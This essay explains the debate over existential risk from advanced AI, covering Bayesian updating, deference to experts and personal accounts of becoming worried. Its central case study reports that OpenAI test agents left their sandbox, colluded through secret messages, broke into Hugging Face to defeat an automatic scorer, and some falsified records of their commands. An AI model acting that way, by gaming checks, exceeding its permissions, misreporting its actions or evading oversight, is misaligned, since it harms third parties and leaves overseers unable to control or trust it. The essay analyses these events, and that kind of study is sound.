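# How people come to worry about advanced AI, why others dismiss the worry, and how the two sides can argue well

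## The worry about advanced AI and the events that spread it

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Others with the same training find the idea absurd. They disagree about advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as people across most intellectual work, including systems nobody has built yet. In its simplest form, the worry is that such systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to correct them.

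### How the worry works

Developers train an AI system rather than writing out its behavior line by line. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The behavior that scores well can differ from what the developer wanted. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recalls a well-known case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets again and again and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

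A slightly wrong goal does no harm in a game. The concerned, meaning people who think the danger is high enough to call for action now, worry about a far more capable system with such a goal. They argue that it would tend to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would stop it from reaching the goal, and that people might fail to overcome that resistance. Skeptics, who have considered this argument and find it weak, reject different steps in it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves.

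Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an important AI system. Either can occur without the other. For example, a group could cause an existential catastrophe without any loss of control by using an obedient AI system to design and spread a lethal disease. In the Associated Press explainer *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, Veiga (2026) sorts doomsday scenarios into those where AI takes control from people and those where a rogue state or criminal misuses it.

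A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, around 2009. Stated estimates range from LeCun's "less than 0.01%" to the "more than 95%" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic people to worry about AI. The numbers are hard to compare because people have different outcomes and time spans in mind. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a chance of about 20% that building it would cause extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, also gives 50%, on the condition that someone builds superintelligence, so he and Christiano agree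 less than the matching figures suggest.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors with little or no human help. It matters to the argument because it could leave people less time to notice and fix mistakes. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin goes further, arguing that once models are more capable than the people who train them, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. But people disagree about whether greater capability brings loss of control, and a definition can't settle that disagreement.

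### From a few writers to a public dispute

The worry about advanced AI dates from the early years of the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing objectives of their own. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea behind recursive self-improvement. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion."

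For decades, the argument was made mostly by writers and philosophers. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded a small institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he developed the argument largely online. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

Many of the people building AI joined the warnings in 2023. In March, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton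 and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newspaper critics soon suggested that the executives had signed for publicity or to obtain rules that would protect their own companies, and that suspicion has persisted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in an isolated environment with no internet access. But agents left that environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

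The basic facts are not in serious doubt. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents, and the company publicly admitted it the next day. In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing.

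Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and took no payment. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, since released to the public, accounted for roughly 5%.

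The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test without solving it. The reason they most often recorded for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the cheating would pass. The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The effort gained the agents nothing, because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not include the check they were trying to defeat. In some of their recorded reasoning, the agents called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead. However, Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their concealment was aimed mainly at the scorer.

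People still dispute how well OpenAI contained its models, and so how much the escape reveals about them. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an essay for Lawfare, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, then described the result in terms that advertised its models' power. OpenAI concedes that it ran the tests with reduced safeguards. One researcher told Scientific American that the test environment appeared neither well isolated nor well monitored, while another said that outsiders could not fully judge the failure without more detail from the company. The outside investigation does not supply that detail, because under its agreement with OpenAI it covered the agents' behavior, almost entirely between July 7 and 13, and left out the safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

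Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, emphasizes that limit, with reason, because the public has mainly OpenAI's word about containment. But Higgins also writes that the agents coordinated as instructed, which OpenAI's account contradicts. The company says it trains some models to work in groups but had not enabled communication in these tests.

The two readings are less opposed than they sound. Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they looked for a way out, which is what troubles people worried about advanced AI. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that developers had long expected such an incident and still do not know how to prevent one.

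The incident was also not a full loss of control. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control" of its technology, but the company began stopping the test runs once an alert on July 19 led its staff to look. The more serious failure was that nobody at OpenAI knew for more than a week that the runs needed stopping. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared with the help of more than 100 independent experts, came out before that summer. It found early signs of some relevant abilities in the systems of the time, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and it called the likelihood of such a loss "unusually ambiguous." The incident is evidence about those abilities and about one company's monitoring, but it doesn't show whether a system could hold out against people who were trying to stop it.

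Within days, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

### The autumn of 2026

On September 8, six weeks after more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for the means to pace AI development, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill all humans by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years (Fortune, 2026). By September 10 Christiano had warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026), while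 the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. On September 13 President Trump played down the need for government checks, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. He hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House on September 24. Analysts then told ABC News that the two countries shared the risk but remained competitors (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion," Good's phrase from 1965, could threaten human survival. On November 20, the day after he and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Trump said they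 had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

Others had already said most of what Coxon said, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) asks why this warning spread when so many had not. Martin, a policy analyst, points to the Hugging Face incident, to Anthropic's disclosure that users had sought help with research relevant to biological weapons, and to the slowly growing number of worried scientists and of ordinary people who had seen for themselves what AI can do. This account is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect of each cause, and the timing alone can't separate them.

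### Who is arguing, and skepticism versus dismissal

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their leaders warn about a product they continue to build. Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human direction. Some, like Hubinger, work for the developers, and others work at nonprofits such as METR. Academic AI researchers are divided, as the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun shows.

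Critics of present harms care most about what AI companies already do, including discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power, and many suspect that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. Opponents of regulation fear that rules made in alarm will do more harm than good. The investor Marc Andreessen, who puts his p(doom) at zero, is among the best-known of these opponents.

Many people fit none of these descriptions. The security specialists in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight because of incidents already on record, but they see no reason to panic. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext to entrench American companies or intensify the rivalry with China.

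Anyone in this dispute can reject a warning through skepticism or dismissal. Skeptics have looked at the argument and found it weak. Others dismiss the warning because of who gives it, why, or how it sounds, without answering the argument. As a rough test, an objection is skeptical rather than dismissive if it would still apply to the same warning from somebody with nothing to gain.

The Hugging Face incident produced clear examples of both. A reader told the technology newsletter Platformer that it was "basically a marketing pitch," because OpenAI depends on investors. Klonick is also suspicious of OpenAI's motives, and borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a technology by accepting exaggerated claims about its power. But Klonick accepts that the breach happened and that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, then argues from the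 evidence that the remedy is audits, incident reporting and liability. Someone who disagreed could answer Klonick's argument point by point, but could answer the reader's remark only by disputing OpenAI's motive.

A company's motives still have some bearing on whether to believe its claims. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to discount claims it makes without evidence about how powerful its models are. But that motive doesn't weaken Hugging Face's own report of the attack or the transcripts that outside researchers read.

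People who worry about advanced AI can be dismissive too. Platformer answered the marketing theory with relevant facts: the company had failed to notice the breach for days, and law enforcement was involved. But it then compared such suspicions to those of climate deniers, which characterizes the people who hold them without addressing the claim. A skeptic with a better argument than the reader's would be right to object to that comparison.

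## How much a new piece of evidence should change a mind

Someone who reads about the Hugging Face incident may become much more worried, slightly more worried or no more worried at all. Probability theory shows whether a change of mind, toward worry or away from it, fits what the person believed beforehand. This makes it a useful standard for judging such changes, though it doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

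### Updating with odds

Updating means changing the probability one gives to a claim in response to evidence. The standard method comes from Thomas Bayes, an 18th-century British clergyman, and people who follow it call themselves Bayesians. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with a 7 in 12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5.

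A Bayesian updates by multiplying the old odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines this ratio as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An alarming event can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If almost any capable system would have broken out of a test set up like OpenAI's, the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about whether people will be able to control later systems.

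Suppose someone gives a 2% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI and moves to 20% after an incident. Their odds have risen about twelvefold, from 2:98 (about 0.02) to 20:80 (0.25), so they have treated the incident as about twelve times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. That is a large ratio, and anyone who makes this move should be able to explain why such an incident would be so unlikely if no catastrophe were coming.

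### Why expected evidence should already count

The same person had some expectation, before the incident, of whether one would happen. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky sets out the rule that connects that expectation to the later change. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, with each weighted by how likely one thinks it is. If H is the claim and E the evidence, then

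P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

where P(H|E) is the probability one would give to the claim after seeing the evidence.

In the example, P(H) is 0.02 and P(H|E) is 0.20. The last term can't be negative, so the person must have given the incident a chance of at most 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%, beforehand. The chance would be as high as 10% only if a period without an incident would have convinced them there was no risk at all. If it would only have lowered their estimate of the risk to 1%, they must have given the incident a chance of about 5%.

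Someone who thought the incident 90% likely could coherently move from 2% to 2.2% at most. If they had fully expected it and still jumped to 20%, either the 2% or the 20% was wrong, though the arithmetic doesn't show which.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the work of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. If an accused woman was afraid in prison, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches supposedly pretend to be innocent. If fear raises the probability of guilt, though, calm has to lower it.

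People make the same mistake about AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments (ones that don't depend on observation) for comfort. A skeptic makes the reverse mistake by counting every year without an incident as evidence of safety and blaming every breakout on bad configuration.

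The evidence on each side needn't be equally strong, though. A dangerous system might behave well in a test to pass it, so good behavior could be weak evidence of safety while an attempt to escape is strong evidence of danger. A person can consistently hold both views as long as they expect good behavior more often than escape attempts and count it as at least some evidence of safety.

### When the gut moves late

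Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the essay about a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a new model comes out that is better than the last one, people who weren't worried become worried, even though they had expected better models. He thinks they had accepted an argument in the abstract while still expecting, at a gut level, that life would go on as normal. Their gut feeling changes only when they see what was predicted.

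One of his own examples is about whether he lives in a computer simulation, which has little to do with danger. In the spring of 2023 he opened a paper describing 25 AI agents in a world like that of the game The Sims, and he felt himself become more inclined to believe that he does live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. By his own account, he had learned nothing that should have changed his view.

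He found a similar problem in his 2021 report. It put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

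The essay shows how this can make a person inconsistent. Suppose someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart." They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 18%. Then a scary smart model arrives and their estimate rises to 50%. If they had known they would react like this, and trusted the reaction, they should have started at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. In principle, they could lose money. At 20%, they would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, and would later have to hand it over when they thought it was worth $50.

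Even so, Carlsmith stresses that the direction of a future change is often predictable. The person who starts at 42% has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. A skeptic may also have good reason to expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If they pass the one-mile mark and see no sign ruling out a waterfall, it rises to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be catastrophic is in a similar position.

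The rule does limit the size of the increase. Nobody should think their probability has more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

### Errors and information in a late reaction

Carlsmith usually takes a late gut reaction as a sign that the earlier estimate was too low. This needs an argument, since the later estimate may be the mistaken one. He gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. He says that which estimate to trust is a judgment call, and that he tends to trust his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then.

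Bas van Fraassen introduced a version of this idea, called the reflection principle, in 1984. It requires people to adopt today whatever probability they know they will hold tomorrow. Spohn (2023) reports that the principle is well known to hold only under restrictions, and the phobia shows why some restriction is necessary. People should defer to their later selves when they expect to learn something, but not when they only expect to be frightened or surrounded by frightened colleagues.

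Research on other subjects gives some reason to distrust large swings in belief. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that can be used before anyone knows the right answer. They square each change in a person's probability, add up the squares, and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian the two are equal on average, so someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably making a mistake. In data from more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. In *How Much Can I Make*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to Americans' expectations about their wages and found about five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified.

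People can also underreact to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted to weak signals, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong ones. The switch came at signals that were right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If the same holds for AI, a steady supply of impressive demonstrations will move people too much, and a rare event with a likelihood ratio of 12 will move them too little. It may well not hold, because participants didn't have to work out for themselves how strong the evidence was.

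Other late reactions reflect new information, because the details of an event are evidence as well as the kind of event it was. Someone could have expected AI agents to break out of a test one day without expecting the developer's staff to take more than a week to realize that they had to stop it. That delay bears directly on whether people would keep control of a more capable system, so it is a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

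A person can also learn something by thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how Einstein worked out in 1915 that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for at least fifty years, so Einstein had no new data, yet he was right to become more confident in his theory. The simplest form of Bayesian updating doesn't allow for this, because it assumes people already know everything that follows from their beliefs. It also has trouble with someone who thinks of a possibility for the first time. If a person said 2% before ever considering how an AI system might get around its overseers, they had no plan for updating on that possibility, so a later jump doesn't violate one.

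To help separate these cases, a person can write down before an event how likely it seems and what they would believe if it happened. Someone who didn't can still try to name what surprised them. If they can't, and they haven't followed the argument any further than before, their reaction is mostly evidence about their earlier estimate, not about AI. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" at that point and adopting the better estimate, though I would add that the old estimate is sometimes the better one.

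### Waiting for direct evidence

Many scientists give little weight to a claim about something unprecedented until there is direct evidence for it, however good the abstract argument looks. This habit is reasonable. If an argument has six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that every step is right is only about 26%, and a faulty step may go unnoticed until an experiment exposes it. If a step is wrong, the conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the argument would no longer support it.

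People who hold this standard may have no p(doom), even if they give a number when pressed. Some Bayesians allow a person to have no probability for some claims. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called even that too generous. But he also doubts that estimating the risk makes methodological sense, and Carlsmith suspects that this doubt is the deeper disagreement.

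Carlsmith's reply is aimed at skeptics who do give numbers. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% and says they will take it seriously once the argument appears in a journal like *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, then their estimate should already be above 0.1%. The same goes for someone who was waiting for experts to worry and could see that more experts were likely to start worrying. The reply has less force against someone who declines to give a number, although they still have to decide what to do, and in practice it is easy to treat "no estimate" as zero.

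Both sides can cite Einstein's case. It shows that reasoning alone can justify more confidence, but his reasoning ended in a figure that astronomers had already measured. The argument for existential risk has had fewer such matches with observation. The Hugging Face incident supports the step in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended, and a consistent empiricist should count it, but it doesn't support the step in which people try and fail to stop the system. Direct evidence of that failure might come only with the catastrophe itself, so anyone waiting for evidence needs to say in advance what lesser evidence would be enough.

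Being cautious in a prediction is different from being cautious in a decision. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, a cautious person forecasting revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. A scientist can refuse to predict a catastrophe and still support precautions against one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many experts said there was little evidence that masks worked and didn't recommend wearing them, even though a mask costs little and might have helped.

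Slowing AI development has downsides too, including delays to whatever good the technology would do, so caution doesn't automatically favor the concerned. A precaution is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its downsides. For a precaution with small downsides, such as requiring companies to report incidents, a probability of 2% may be more than enough, and whether the right number is 2% or 20% hardly matters. The difference could matter a great deal for a long halt to development.

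### How many sources a crowd is worth

Most people can't check the technical arguments, so they rely on deference, which means adopting a belief because people they trust hold it. This isn't irrational, but it is hard to work out how much to change your mind when many people agree.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The guru's opinion may be good evidence, but a blind follower's agreement adds nothing to it. The weight of a follower's agreement is the probability that they agree when the guru is right, divided by the probability that they agree when the guru is wrong. For a blind follower both are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman shows that this can also be true of followers who aren't blind. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, for example, adds nothing if they are equally likely to agree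 whether the guru is right or wrong.

Warnings from several experts can justify a much larger change of mind if the experts reached their views independently than if they are repeating one another. Suppose five experts give the same warning, and one expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all five reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, and a person who starts at 2% should move to about 83%. If four of them are repeating the first, the ratio is still 3 and the person should move to about 6%.

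Real experts usually fall somewhere in between. Goldman says a second expert's opinion can count either because the expert reached it by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or because the expert checked the first expert's reasons for flaws the first had missed. Evan Hubinger's agreement with Jacob Coxon's warning probably carried some weight for the second reason. But as colleagues at Anthropic, they have likely seen much of the same evidence, so it would be a mistake to treat them as fully independent. The same caution applies to skeptics who all rely on Yann LeCun.

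Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add information, for example, when an outsider doesn't know how reliable the guru is and the follower chose the guru after checking a long record of predictions. The choice itself is then evidence of the guru's reliability. This justifies some deference, but not following whoever is most famous or whoever one's friends follow.

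People are bad at making this correction unprompted. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that participants were as confident in a conclusion when many reports relied on a single source as when the reports relied on independent sources. They call this result *The Illusion of Consensus*. In later work described in RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, though, people gave more weight to a true consensus once they understood that the pollsters in it had gathered their evidence independently.

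The mistake is especially easy to make with news about AI. Dozens of articles described how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but most of the available details came from the same transcripts at OpenAI. Similarly, when people adjust their estimates of p(doom) toward their colleagues' before publishing them, a reader who averages the published numbers counts the same opinions several times. People can reduce this double counting by giving two figures, one based on their own reading of the arguments and another that also accounts for what others think.

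## First-person accounts of becoming worried

Few people who have written about changing their minds on AI describe doing any arithmetic. But most say what they used to believe and what changed that, so a reader can still ask whether the change was a reasonable response to the evidence.

### Three scientists in 2023

Bengio gives the most detailed account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published in August 2023. He had been a researcher since 1986 and for most of that time had given little thought to how people might misuse his work. Around 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from their own. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries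 away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He was also glad that other people worked on safety.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two it impressed him more and more. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though its makers had probably changed little besides the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on his own method for giving AI the deliberate reasoning it lacked, and he began to think AI might soon acquire it. His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the letter calling for a pause, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

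Much of this change was a reasonable response to new evidence. Bengio already accepted that superhuman AI could be dangerous, so learning that it might be near should have made him more worried. His conclusion about controllability is harder to explain that way, because he could have done the same reading years earlier. He attributes the delay to how painful it was to ask whether his life's work had been harmful, and he thinks people tend to brush such questions aside to protect their good opinion of themselves. His 20-month-old grandchild was often on his mind, and he wrote that some days he wished he could still push the subject away. He told TIME that month that he intended to move his work toward technical safety research.

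Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's mentor, describes a faster change. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away," according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. By May 2023 his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years, as Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported. Better models were part of the reason, but he had also dropped his long-held assumption that the brain was the more powerful kind of system. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives his reasons. A large language model has far fewer connections than a brain, yet by Hinton's reckoning it knows a thousand times as much as a person. When one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have it too, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

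Hinton announced that month that he was leaving Google. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason. He also wanted to discuss safety without thinking about the company's business, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." His job had limited what he said in public, but he had changed his mind while he still worked there. He went on to warn audiences and reporters, though he told them he had no simple solution. In 2023 he also said, "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*. He has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

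Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other. Their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had persuaded the other, but they aren't fully independent, because they had similar training and were watching the same few models. In his essay, Bengio also credits a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 for part of the argument, the claim that once digital machines reach human level, they will automatically go beyond it. Bengio had already signed the pause letter by then, so the talk can't have caused his first alarm.

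Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and self-reference. He had criticized the language models that came before ChatGPT, and many people trusted his judgment on them. In June 2023 he told Kim, in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, that he used to think it would be hundreds of years before any machine came close to a human mind. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and started writing poetry. All this took about 20 years, and the pace kept increasing. He said that having his core beliefs collapse was traumatic, that he thought about AI practically all the time, and that he hadn't been so depressed in a very long time.

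His change was less sudden than it sounded. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a transcript with commentary, notes that he had said similar things in private since at least 2014, and years before the podcast he had told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. His change was also only partial. In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he calls it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities. This is consistent with his worry, since a system that is unreliable now can still become dangerous.

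Much of Hofstadter's distress was about what the machines implied about people. He had never expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and the surprise made him wonder whether the human mind was as complex as he had believed. His surprise is a reason to think intelligence is easier to build than he had supposed, but it has little bearing on whether people could control the result. He said it wasn't clear whether AI would destroy humanity, and he described no change in his own work. When Kim asked what people could learn from earlier fears of fire, he suggested caution, then added that people might already have set the forest alight.

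### Four responses to the summer of 2026

In *It's worse*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) places his earlier self on the optimistic side, close to Marc Andreessen, who had written that slowing AI would lead to deaths. Gans doubted the scenario in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips wipes out humanity. He also argued that the worst harms could only come from AI that was already powerful, and that such AI might be very useful. He therefore preferred to let development continue and act once there was evidence that harm was close, and he had told people in advance that such evidence would change his mind. METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26. Four days later, Gans wrote that the evidence had come much faster than he had imagined and that, by his own argument, he had to change his view.

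This is close to the advice to write down beforehand what one would believe if an event happened. But Gans hadn't specified what evidence would be enough, so nobody can check whether the incident met his standard. Another person could have followed the same rule, blamed OpenAI's weak containment, and kept waiting. Gans had also promised to act when the evidence came, but he admitted that he saw no good options.

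*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who already worked for an AI safety organization. In 2022 the author read a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect catastrophe and found it frightening and intellectually convincing, but did little about it. After getting more involved in the field, the author came to expect that AI would bring mass unemployment and surveillance but probably nothing worse. The author's p(doom) was 5% to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way." While working on a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the author scoffed at the idea that a model would decide to escape in the middle of a test, but OpenAI's agents later did roughly that.

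The author now thinks a serious loss of control will happen unless society responds, but that a response is more likely than not to change the outcome. The author now also thinks that the companies are more reckless than they had seemed, and that there may be only six months to two years left, which might be too short for governments to react. The author blames the old view on a lack of technical understanding and on wanting a position that was emotionally tolerable, and writes that the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer."

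Both information and emotion contributed to the change. Someone who thought it ridiculous that a model would try to escape from a test should change their mind a lot when one does. But vividness isn't evidence, and the author gives no new p(doom), so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from vividness. The author was frightened afterward, but also calmer in one respect, because their feelings now matched what the argument implied. They didn't change jobs, but felt surer that their work was worthwhile and resolved to reason through the subject openly instead of relying on instinct.

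Ajeya Cotra was worried long before 2026. At METR, she studies how people might lose control of AI, and she previously led a technical AI safety program at the funder Coefficient Giving (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*). She was one of the three researchers who investigated the agents' behavior. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had wrong when she started.

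She had assumed that a few agents got out separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were perhaps garbled, and that the attackers wanted the answers to their test. In fact, hundreds of agents had cooperated to fool the scorer, and their main message board had collected more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She was also surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. On the second-to-last day, the team discovered that agents had been trying to falsify records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

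Cotra had formed her expectations from OpenAI's first announcement and from press reports, so her surprise partly reflects how little the public knew. Her larger conclusion doesn't depend on that. She compared the incident with cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or opened a file they weren't meant to see. Relative to those cases, she wrote, the incident felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. She expects that within six months the best agents will be capable of running a hidden operation inside the company that built them, and she finds it plausible that this could grow into a takeover. The first claim can be at least partly checked at the end of February 2027, but the second is much harder to test.

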